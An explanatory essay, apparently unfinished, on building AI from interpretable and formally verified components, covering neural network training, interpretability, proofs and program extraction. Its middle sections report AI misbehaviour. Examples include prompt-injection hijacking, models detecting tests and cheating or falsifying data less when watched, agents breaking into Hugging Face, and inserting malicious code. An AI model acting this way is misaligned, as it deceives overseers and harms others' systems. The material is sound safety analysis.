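# The safety case for building AI from interpretable, verifiable components

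## What it means to design an AI instead of growing it

Most AI systems in wide use are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that a computer adjusts automatically until the system performs well on examples. Nobody writes down how such a system should translate a sentence or plan a journey, and nobody can fully explain how the finished system does so. Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, have proposed building powerful AI only from components that come with machine-checked proofs of what they do. Other groups hope to rewrite, reshape or restrict existing networks.

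These proposals rest on a distinction between grown and designed AI. A grown system gets its behaviour from training, which automatically adjusts numbers inside the system. A designed system has parts that people chose or checked, and those people can say what each part does and why. Design in this sense is a matter of degree, and real products usually mix the two. For example, a chatbot's network is grown, but programmers wrote the website around it.

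### How a network comes by its abilities

A neural network is a long calculation. Its smallest unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule such as "replace anything negative by zero":

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here b is another adjustable number. Thousands of neurons side by side make a layer, and a large network stacks dozens of layers. A language model takes text coded as numbers and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

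At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The computer takes a passage, say "The capital of France is Paris", hides the last word, and reads off the probability p that the network assigns to "Paris". The error, or loss, is L = −log p. With p = 0.2 it is about 1.61; with p = 1 it would be zero. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and the computer moves each weight a little way downhill:

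w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η is tiny, so p might rise from 0.2 to 0.21 before the computer goes on to the next passage. This process is called gradient descent. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, as tuning trillions of knobs, trillions of times. Later phases of training tune the same knobs to favor answers that people rate highly, or chains of reasoning that end in a correct solution.

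People choose a model's architecture, data and training procedure, but nobody enters a fact about France. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A weight of 0.037 in the twentieth layer is not an instruction, and the same weight may be used in calculations about Paris, a sonnet and a tax return.

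An engineer can nonetheless print every weight in the file and, with enough patience, work out any output by arithmetic. But this knowledge is at the wrong level to explain how the AI works. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares it to explaining a car's differential in terms of quantum fields to someone who wanted to hear about the gears.

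### Who calls AI "grown", and for what point

The description of AI as "grown" has spread widely. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard described a gardener who has watered and weeded a tomato plant but still has no idea how it works. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), credits the phrase "grown more than they are built" to Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei uses the phrase to explain why language models are opaque. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but no such explanation is available when a language model picks one word over another. Developers therefore struggle to predict harmful behaviour or to rule it out. Amodei proposes better instruments, an "MRI for AI", which he expected within five to ten years, though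 he feared that powerful AI might arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same observation, but they conclude that superhuman AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Their book's chapter on how modern AI works is titled "Grown, Not Crafted" (*Resources for Chapter 2*), and an article in Lawfare identifies this point as one of the core sources of danger in their argument. Soares told Mounk that when ordinary software misbehaves, its makers can usually trace the fault to a line of code, but a chatbot that threatens a reporter has no setting for threatening reporters that someone could switch to "false". Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They say its engineers could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it.

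The two camps disagree mostly about how fast interpretability research can catch up, and neither side's figure is based on a measurement. Amodei's is five to ten years, while Yudkowsky and Soares guess in their supplement that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be.

The comparison between training an AI and growing a plant has limits. Engineers can inspect the state of every part of a network, rerun the same process many times, and delete a single component to see what happens, while a gardener can't do the equivalent with a plant. *On Optimism for Interpretability* relies heavily on this advantage. Its publisher, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the answer. It hopes to move from letting a tree grow wild to something like bonsai. Hand-written software can also fail, and Soares gives the Y2K bug as an example.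 Programmers used two-digit years because they were easier to code, which in effect told computers to fail in the year 2000. They were able to repair the bug because they could find the lines of code that caused it.

### Reading a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs by studying its internals. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 definition that likens this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a human can read. Barez and colleagues require that the researcher examine internal parts and establish cause and effect by changing those parts and watching the result. Researchers hope to find circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that carry out one behaviour. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing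 Dallas, in which "Dallas" activates an internal representation of Texas, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

A demonstration by the research lab Transluce shows interpretability work at its best. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, a small Llama model answered 9.11. The researchers found that the model's most active internal units were usually activated by text about the September 11 attacks, calendar dates and Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. When they suppressed those units, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky, who was in the room, applauded, then remarked in the supplement that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

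The usual explanation for why trained networks are hard to understand has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores many more features (internal representations of concepts) than it has dimensions to hold them. For example, a two-dimensional plane can hold three features if they point in directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is on with strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives cos 120° = −0.5, which the network removes by setting negative values to zero. But if two features are on with strength 1, each reads only 0.5. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for vastly more directions that barely interfere with one another. A single neuron is only one axis of such a space, so it responds to a mix of features. To separate them, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. Amodei reports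 that Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in one medium-sized model and suspected that even a small one might contain a billion.

Superposition is now in dispute. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis and point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a model has enough neurons to represent each thing separately. Nick Cammarata helped to publish the early evidence for superposition, including an image neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but now thinks the field misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Other researchers have reached compatible results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the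 Neuron Basis* (2026), found that a model's workings can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of an autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One of their neurons is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, and in each case it adds the name "John".

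All such findings warrant caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to a growing list of cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An explanation therefore has to predict something. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it. This is real evidence, although the comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron.

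Even if people can understand each neuron in a language model on its own, the model may still use too many at once for anyone to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

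### Proofs that a machine checks

Confidence in a program can also come from proof, even if nobody understands why the program works. Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A specification for a sorting program might say that, for any list, the output has the same items in ascending order. Without the words "the same items", a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The aim is then to prove mathematically that the program meets the specification on every input. Testing cannot do this even for small programs. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

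Two kinds of tool do this work, solvers and proof checkers. A solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, or establishes that there are none. Given the condition that x + 1 is less than x, where x is a signed 32-bit integer, it returns 2,147,483,647. That is the largest such integer, and adding one makes the computer's arithmetic wrap round to a negative number. A proof checker, such as Lean, takes a finished proof, for instance that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers, and checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity or a lot of computing power, but checking it is mechanical, so nobody has to trust the person or program that found it. They do have to trust the checker, which can be a fairly small program, and the specification.

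### Four properties that come apart

Discussions of safe AI tend to conflate being interpretable, verified, modular and designed. A part is interpretable if a person can follow how it turns inputs into outputs well enough to predict its outputs on new inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding similarly and includes prediction on arbitrary inputs, which is a demanding standard. A part is verified if a machine has checked a proof that it meets a stated specification. A system is modular if each of its components has a defined input, output and job. It is designed to the extent that people chose or checked those components and can account for them.

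Chess endgame tables are verified without being interpretable. Such a table can give the result under perfect play, and the number of moves to mate, for every position with up to seven pieces. A computer builds it by working backwards from the checkmates, and a second program can check each entry against the entries for positions one move away. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves and follow no plan that a grandmaster could put into words. Even someone who had studied a million entries would have to look up the next position to know how to play it.

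A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, has the opposite problem. A large one is easy to verify but unreadable as a whole. Sharkey and colleagues list decision trees among the models that researchers build to be interpretable, and at ordinary sizes they are. Even in a tree with a million endpoints, any one decision takes only about twenty questions, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and a person could follow it in a minute. But to learn whether the tree ever rejects a certain kind of applicant, that person might have to follow every path, which would take nearly two years of nonstop work at that pace. A computer could check all the paths in moments.

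A short program can be easy to understand and still be wrong. For about nine years, Java's standard library contained a textbook search routine that computed the middle of a range as (low + high) / 2. On lists of more than about a billion items, the sum wraps round to a negative number, as in the solver's example, and the program crashes. People had designed the routine and many had read it, but nobody had proved it correct for the arithmetic that computers use.

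One safe replacement is (x & y) + ((x ^ y) >> 1), where the first term keeps the binary digits that the two numbers share, and the second halves the digits in which they differ. A solver can prove that for non-negative integers this always equals the average, rounded down, and never wraps round. With some thought, a person can see why. But if an automated search produced ten thousand lines in this style with a valid proof attached, a proof checker would accept them and no one would understand them. Whether that program counts as designed depends on the level of detail considered, since people decided what the whole program must do but could not explain any of its lines.

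Modularity is the property that misleads most easily, because neural networks seem to have it. In a transformer, the architecture of today's chatbots, each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers read, so a researcher can remove one block or measure its separate contribution. But these blocks are divisions of the architecture, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not naturally decompose along them. An engineer knows exactly what enters and leaves a block but has no description of its function.

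### Four routes from grown to designed

Proposals for designed AI differ in which of these properties they aim for and how much of the grown network they keep. Extraction turns the algorithm a network has learned into ordinary code. In vericoding, an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification people have approved. A third approach, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability-by-design, keeps the network but constrains its training, for example by limiting how many neurons can be active at once. The last approach leaves the network opaque and puts a formally verified check between it and the world, usually using a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that predicts an action's effects.

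| Route | What people could read | What a machine could prove | What stays grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the algorithm into code | The code, if it is short enough | That the code meets its specification | Nothing that runs, if the code replaces the whole network |
| Have an AI write verified code | The specification, and perhaps the program | That the program meets the specification | The AI that wrote it, which need not run afterwards |
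| Train networks with readable parts | The circuits | Little, without further work | The weights, under constraints |
| Put a proved check around an opaque network | The check and the world model | That any action the check lets through meets the specification, if the world model is right | The whole network, still running |

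## The argument for designed AI, premise by premise

Each of these approaches means extra work for developers, who may end up with a less capable system than the network they started from. The argument for accepting these drawbacks, set out step by step below, starts from the claim that nobody can learn enough about a very capable system by testing it.

1. Testing cannot establish that a very capable system is safe.
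2. A machine-checked proof, or a complete account of how the system works, can cover every case.
3. Useful abilities can take a form that allows such a proof or account.
4. People can state precisely what matters for safety.
5. Guarantees about a system's components yield a guarantee about the whole.
6. Developers would adopt systems built this way.

The conclusion is that people should build powerful AI from interpretable, verified components. Premises 1 and 2 explain why proofs are desirable. If premise 3, 4 or 5 is false, proofs are still desirable, but nobody can get the ones that matter most. If premise 6 is false, developers may sell other systems even if safe designs exist.

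### Tegmark and Omohundro's version

*Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest version of the argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. The paper assumes that an adversary, either a hostile AGI or a person using one, will find any weakness. Training a network to behave better makes bad behaviour rarer, but such an adversary needs to find only one weakness. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want barriers that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and they look to mathematics for them because even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood.

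The goal is called a provably compliant system, meaning any software, hardware or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. The software would be proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula, in which each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy the specification. A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking each action for compliance before allowing it, and compliant hardware is hardware governed by such a contract. For example, a chip in a drone would check the proof attached to the flight software and refuse to start the motors if the proof was missing or invalid. An AI could write both the program and the proof, but people would have to trust the hardware, the specification and the proof checker. One existing checker is about 300 lines of Python.

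Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy this way will mostly not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. Networks are good at learning because gradient descent has a gradient to follow, while a search through all possible Python programs has none. But they argue that this advantage disappears once training is over, and that ordinary parallel code could then run the same algorithm just as efficiently. Networks would discover the algorithms, and an AI would then turn them into verified code, either by extracting them from the network or by what Tegmark (2025), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, calls vericoding. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to put all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, in which case the safe version would arrive after the dangerous one.

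The plan also has a gap at the training stage. Peter McCluskey (2023) points out, in a review also titled *Provably Safe AI*, that training a new network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it. If the best chips run only proved programs, nobody can use them to train the networks that are supposed to discover the algorithms. An exception for training would need its own proof that nothing harmful can leak out.

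### One proof against 585 years of tests

Suppose that a function of two 32-bit numbers gives a wrong answer for a single pair, perhaps because a saboteur planted the error. Testing every pair at a billion a second would take about 585 years, so a year of random testing would have about a 1 in 585 chance of finding the error.

A proof can cover all the pairs in a few lines. Take the averaging formula (x & y) + ((x ^ y) >> 1). In any one column of binary digits, x and y add up to 2 if both digits are 1, and to 1 if exactly one of them is. The term x & y marks the columns of the first sort and x ^ y marks the second, so

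x + y = 2(x & y) + (x ^ y)

Halving both sides and rounding down gives the formula. The result never wraps round, because an average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers. The same proof works for 64-bit numbers, for which the tests would take about 10²² years.

A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different prompts of a thousand tokens. Testers can only sample them and draw statistical conclusions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This chance drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

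That bound gives little assurance against an adversary, who doesn't choose inputs at random and can try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports tests in which the security firm Gray Swan tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in material it had to read. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of success, down from 27 per cent with the previous model. This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker would still get through.

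### Models that can tell a test from real use

The 3/n rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. The score was the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing earns 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of three commercial families did best. The models were asked directly, so the scores don't show whether they would consider the question unprompted. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could also separate test prompts from ordinary ones from the internal activity of any of six models.

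Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, encountered the problem when it tested Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

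Adding one sentence to a task can change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look inside a sister model, Mythos 5.2, and in 43 per cent of audit transcripts the tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the company does not report how large the effect was, or whether it made the model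 look better or worse.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' choices in safety tests with similar choices in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the test measured substantially improved its results, and an incorrect description substantially worsened them. That may explain why peralice's added line had such an effect, since it mentioned behaviour as well as a benchmark. These findings don't prove that models hide dangerous aims, but they do mean that a good or bad score may partly reflect a model's guess about the test.

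A perfect score on a safety test can also mislead if the developer has fixed only the specific behaviour being tested. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with decoy servers. Astra never attacked them, whereas its predecessor did so 55 per cent of the time. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by the news outlet Transformer, suspected that OpenAI was suppressing specific problems instead of fixing their causes. In a different simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra tried to slip malicious code into other people's software, although it often considered that the setting might not be real.

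### Why statistics are enough for bridges and drugs

Engineers certify many dangerous machines without proving them safe. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) observes that engineers rely on estimated failure rates for bridges, drones and self-driving cars. Engineers did formally verify software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions.

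Tegmark and Omohundro's comparison with medicine helps this side of the argument. They want developers to prove to a regulator that an AI is safe, as drug companies must for new drugs. But drug companies do that with clinical trials, which are statistical tests on a sample of people. In an earlier talk of the same name (2023), Tegmark proposed that the law require at least quantitative safety bounds, and a large enough trial could in principle supply those.

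OpenAI already runs something like a trial. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace, and used another model to flag misbehaviour. That model raised 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for the previous model, and none of the gravest kind, reserved for actions that form part of a wider harmful plan. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of such actions is probably below one in 18,000, if the simulation is faithful and the monitor misses nothing. After release, OpenAI also monitors the model whenever it uses tools, but the company reports that Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than earlier models' reasoning was.

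This is a good way to find out which of two models misbehaves less. A bound of one in 18,000 may be tolerable for a carelessly deleted file, but not for an event that must never happen. Showing that an event happens less than once in a billion runs would take three billion runs without it. Bridges and drugs are also easier to test than models, because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, and a drug acts the same whether or not it is in a trial. Premise 1 therefore holds for failures that must not happen even once, and for systems that face adversaries or respond to signs of a test. For other failures, testing and monitoring can be enough.

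### What a proof can reach

A common objection to premise 2 is Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. But developers need only one program that does the job and has a proof, and they can reject the rest.

The other half of the premise, about a complete account of how a system works, is weaker. A description that predicts a neuron correctly 95 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in twenty, and the dangerous case may be among those errors. Even people who read the whole system can miss an error, as programmers did with Java's search routine. Understanding helps people decide what to prove and how to prove it, but only a proof covers every input. In a small example that Tegmark described, software extracted the addition algorithm that a network had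 learned, and his team then proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

### Why "the only path" goes too far

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that there is no other path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms (every possible situation that fits them) has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states. So if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AGI may well find.

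For the computer alone, this is right in principle. A full description of a finite machine determines what it will do, so anyone with unlimited time could prove every true claim about it by going through its states. But one gigabyte of memory has roughly 2 to the power of eight billion states, which is too many to check. A team could spend a year looking for a proof, fail, and learn little about whether the system is safe. The number of states may also prevent an adversary from finding a flaw.

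The argument does not apply to the world outside the computer, because nobody has axioms that settle how people, viruses or the weather will behave. If the axioms put no limit on wind speed, for example, nobody can prove that a drone will stay on course, since they allow a wind of 1,000 kilometres an hour. The drone may still be safe, because no such wind will ever blow. Similarly, McCluskey points out that if a specification demands more safety than people need, a system may be safe enough and still have no proof. McCluskey nonetheless gives the strategy about a 50 per cent chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the whole world required it.

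The paper's subtitle refers to controllable AGI, but its abstract refers to a path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. If only a mathematical proof counts as a guarantee, then proof is almost by definition the only path to one. Other measures, such as restricting what a system can reach or not building the most dangerous systems, might provide control at an acceptable level of risk. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro agreed with most of its specific criticisms but expected much stronger adversaries and much more mathematically capable AI within a decade. That forecast is a reason to prepare proofs, but it doesn't show that every other measure will fail.

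The premises support a more modest conclusion. Where a component's failure would be catastrophic, or an adversary can choose its inputs, a checked proof of the right specification is better evidence than any feasible number of tests. In those cases, developers should use components with such proofs where practical, and keep testing everything the proofs don't cover. Chip designers already do this, proving some blocks of a processor correct and running random simulations on the whole processor.

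### Questions for the other four premises

How widely this conclusion applies depends first on how much of a large network's ability people can convert into a checkable form, and what they lose in doing so. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far too big for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software will beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

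Premise 4 raises the question of which harms anyone can define exactly. Omohundro thinks coarse rules would be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Premise 5 raises the question of whether safe parts can be dangerous in combination. Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a program that only answers questions. If someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and passes each answer to a robot, the result is an agent.

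Premise 6 concerns how much capability, money and time developers would give up, and whether their rivals would have to do the same. Even if all six premises are true, someone still has to write the specification, and proving that a system meets it does not protect people whom the specification's author wants to harm.

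## Turning a trained network's algorithm into code that can be checked

Extraction is the most direct test of premise 3, that useful abilities can take a form that allows a proof or a complete account. It often works for small networks that do one exact task. In language models, researchers have so far replaced only some parts, and have found that a model can bypass a replaced part.

### From a small network to a few lines of Python

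The addition program that Tegmark described came from MIPS, a system that turns small trained networks into Python automatically. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built it for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, h, forward as memory. At each step

h_new = f(h_old, x) and y = g(h_new)

where x is the next input, y is the output, and f and g are small neural networks. To add two binary numbers, for instance, x is a pair of digits, starting from the ones column, and y is a digit of the sum.

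MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Five numbers describe a network's size (the size of its memory, and the width and depth of both f and g), which gives about 75 million combinations. MIPS tries larger and larger networks until one gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right, then searches back down for the smallest network that also gets them all right. Addition, for example, needs a memory of only two numbers.

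Even in a network this small the weights look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. If the memory follows the rule h_new = Wh + Vx + b, multiplying it by any invertible matrix A leaves the outputs unchanged, as long as W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV, b becomes Ab and g undoes the multiplication. MIPS chooses an A that makes W nearly diagonal, so that the numbers in memory interact as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network trained to add up the last five items of a list, the program extracted without these steps contains lines such as next_b = b−c−d−e+x+480. With them, the program stores the last five items in a, b, c, d and e and returns a+b+c+d+e.

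The next step converts the decimals in the network's memory into bits or whole numbers. When the researchers ran the addition network on its training examples and plotted the two numbers in its memory, the points fell into four tight clusters. These clusters encoded two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching the four pairs of bits to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

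If the memory holds whole numbers, the points fall on a regular grid instead. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the memory takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides them all is 1.5. Each value therefore has the form

h = 1.5k + 0.2

with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. The value for k = 3 would be 4.7, which is simply missing from the sample. When the memory has several dimensions, MIPS does the same with areas or volumes in place of gaps.

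Once the memory holds only bits or whole numbers, f and g are tables that list an output for every input, and MIPS looks for short formulas that reproduce them. For whole numbers it tries a linear formula first and then works through every formula of up to six symbols. It prints the formulas inside a loop. For addition, with clearer names for the variables, the two lines that matter are

```
digit     = carry ^ s ^ t
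new_carry = carry + s + t > 1
```

This is the way children learn to add in columns, but in base two. It is also easy to prove correct. In each column, the digit plus twice the new carry equals the old carry plus s plus t. That total can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are four cases to check. Multiplying the equation for column i (counting from zero) by 2ⁱ and adding up all n columns makes every carry except the last cancel, which leaves

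result + 2ⁿ × (last carry) = first number + second number

The method works for numbers of any length, as long as there is room for the last carry. The proof is short because it follows the carry from column to column, and nobody could see the carry among the network's decimals.

Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved the narrower result that it correctly adds ten-digit binary numbers. There are only about a million pairs of such numbers, so a computer could have tested them all in about a second. The experiment is still valuable because it shows that one can get from a network's weights to a proof. The proof covers the program and not the network it came from, but that hardly matters if people run the program instead of the network.

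### What MIPS could and could not extract

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark, most of them sums of recent items, copies of earlier items, and operations on bits. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given a pair of example lists and three attempts per task. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and neither system solved another 19. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since current models write far harder programs. Michaud and colleagues said that their benchmark could never show MIPS outperforming a language model.

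The selection of tasks matters more, because the researchers dropped every task on which their networks failed to reach 100 per cent accuracy. The success rate of 32 out of 62 therefore covers only tasks that a small network had already learned perfectly. MIPS found no correct program for some tasks that look easy, such as reporting the largest number so far or deciding whether brackets balance. In some cases, noise in the network put a few wrong entries in the tables, and no short formula fits a table with mistakes. In others, such as finding the most common digit, the network stored its running tally as a continuous quantity, so there were no bits or whole numbers to find.

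Some of the correct programs were also hard to read. MIPS printed a condition with six clauses for the AND of two digits, which a programmer would write with a single symbol.

### Recovering programs from transformers

Transformers process text differently from recurrent networks, using components called attention heads in each layer. These heads let every position in the text collect information from other positions, or only from earlier ones in chatbots. A head scores how relevant each position is to the current one, turns the scores into percentages, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information at those positions.

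The programming language RASP has instructions that mirror these operations. They select positions, combine what those positions hold, and apply a function at each one. A compiler can turn a RASP program into a transformer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers use such programs to benchmark interpretability methods because they know in advance what algorithm the network contains.

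Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) went in the opposite direction, from trained weights to a program, in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their method first rewrites the transformer as a program with a variable for each path that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if a linear formula can replace layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position. For a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, this program had 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes whatever has almost no effect on the output, which in this case left three lines. These lines calculate each letter's share of the string and output the letter with the largest share.

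The researchers trained networks of up to four layers, with up to 256 numbers per position, on strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, they obtained networks that still worked on the longer strings, and the method found short programs for these. Another 17 tasks involved recognising simple formal languages. On these, 14 networks worked on longer strings, and the method succeeded with nine of the 14. It failed with the networks that did not work on longer strings.

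This suggests that a network tends to contain a short program if it has learned a general rule, but not if it relies on a patchwork of shortcuts. A failed extraction may therefore mean that the network relies on shortcuts. It may also reflect a limitation of the method, which failed five times on networks that did generalise.

Huang and colleagues counted a program as a success if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of random test strings. Since the two might differ on as many as one string in ten, we could infer little about the network from a proof about the program. For the proof to apply to the system in use, the program would have to run in the network's place.

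Tools for proving things about such programs now exist. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for C-RASP, a variant of RASP that works by counting. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets so far, and accepts the string if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the totals match. The verifier can prove that two programs accept exactly the same strings, of any length, or find a string on which they differ. Jiang and colleagues combined it with a search that proposes programs to match a target and adds each string on which the two differ to its examples. For 15 of 18 languages, they found a program provably equivalent to the target within 300 seconds. No verifier can succeed every time, because the general problem is undecidable.

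These programs came from a search through possible programs, not from a trained transformer. However, Huang and colleagues proved that a restricted version of their language, with rounded numbers and no direct access to positions, defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. Someone could therefore try to decompile a transformer with one tool and verify the resulting program with the other.

*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) combines training, extraction and proof in one system. Its small networks learn rules about family trees and graphs. For the rule "has a father", software calculated the range of values one network's final number can take. That number is always about −8.4 for a person with no father in the data and about 15.4 for a person with one, so its sign gives the right answer in family trees of any size. The system proved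 the network equivalent to the intended rule in 74 of 100 training runs, ten on each of ten main tasks.

Proving a network correct was harder than training one that made no errors in testing. For the relation "is a sister of", six of ten networks made no errors on held-out test data, but the system could prove only one of the ten correct. Hara and Watanabe also had to supply the exact rule in advance for the system to compare the network with, and anyone who has such a rule could program it directly.

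### Python inside a language model

Researchers have also tried replacing parts of much larger networks, with up to about three billion weights. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, gave a language model examples of which words each attention head draws on, and had it write Python functions that predict each head's pattern from the text alone. A function might link each word to the one before it, or link every word to the first. Writing the functions for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

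In GPT-2, TinyLlama and a three-billion-weight Llama model, the researchers then replaced the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with patterns computed by Python functions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 per cent on average, and scores on six sets of multiple-choice questions barely fell. The functions capture part of what the heads do, because using functions of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been swapped.

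But this is still far from a language model written in Python, because the functions specify only where a head gets its information, and trained weights still determine what it passes on. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first, and many heads send most of their attention to the first word regardless of the text. In TinyLlama, deleting the chosen heads did no more harm than replacing them, for up to about a quarter of all heads. Many of the remaining heads match their best function poorly, and the method proves nothing about any of them.

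### Proving that a circuit matches its network

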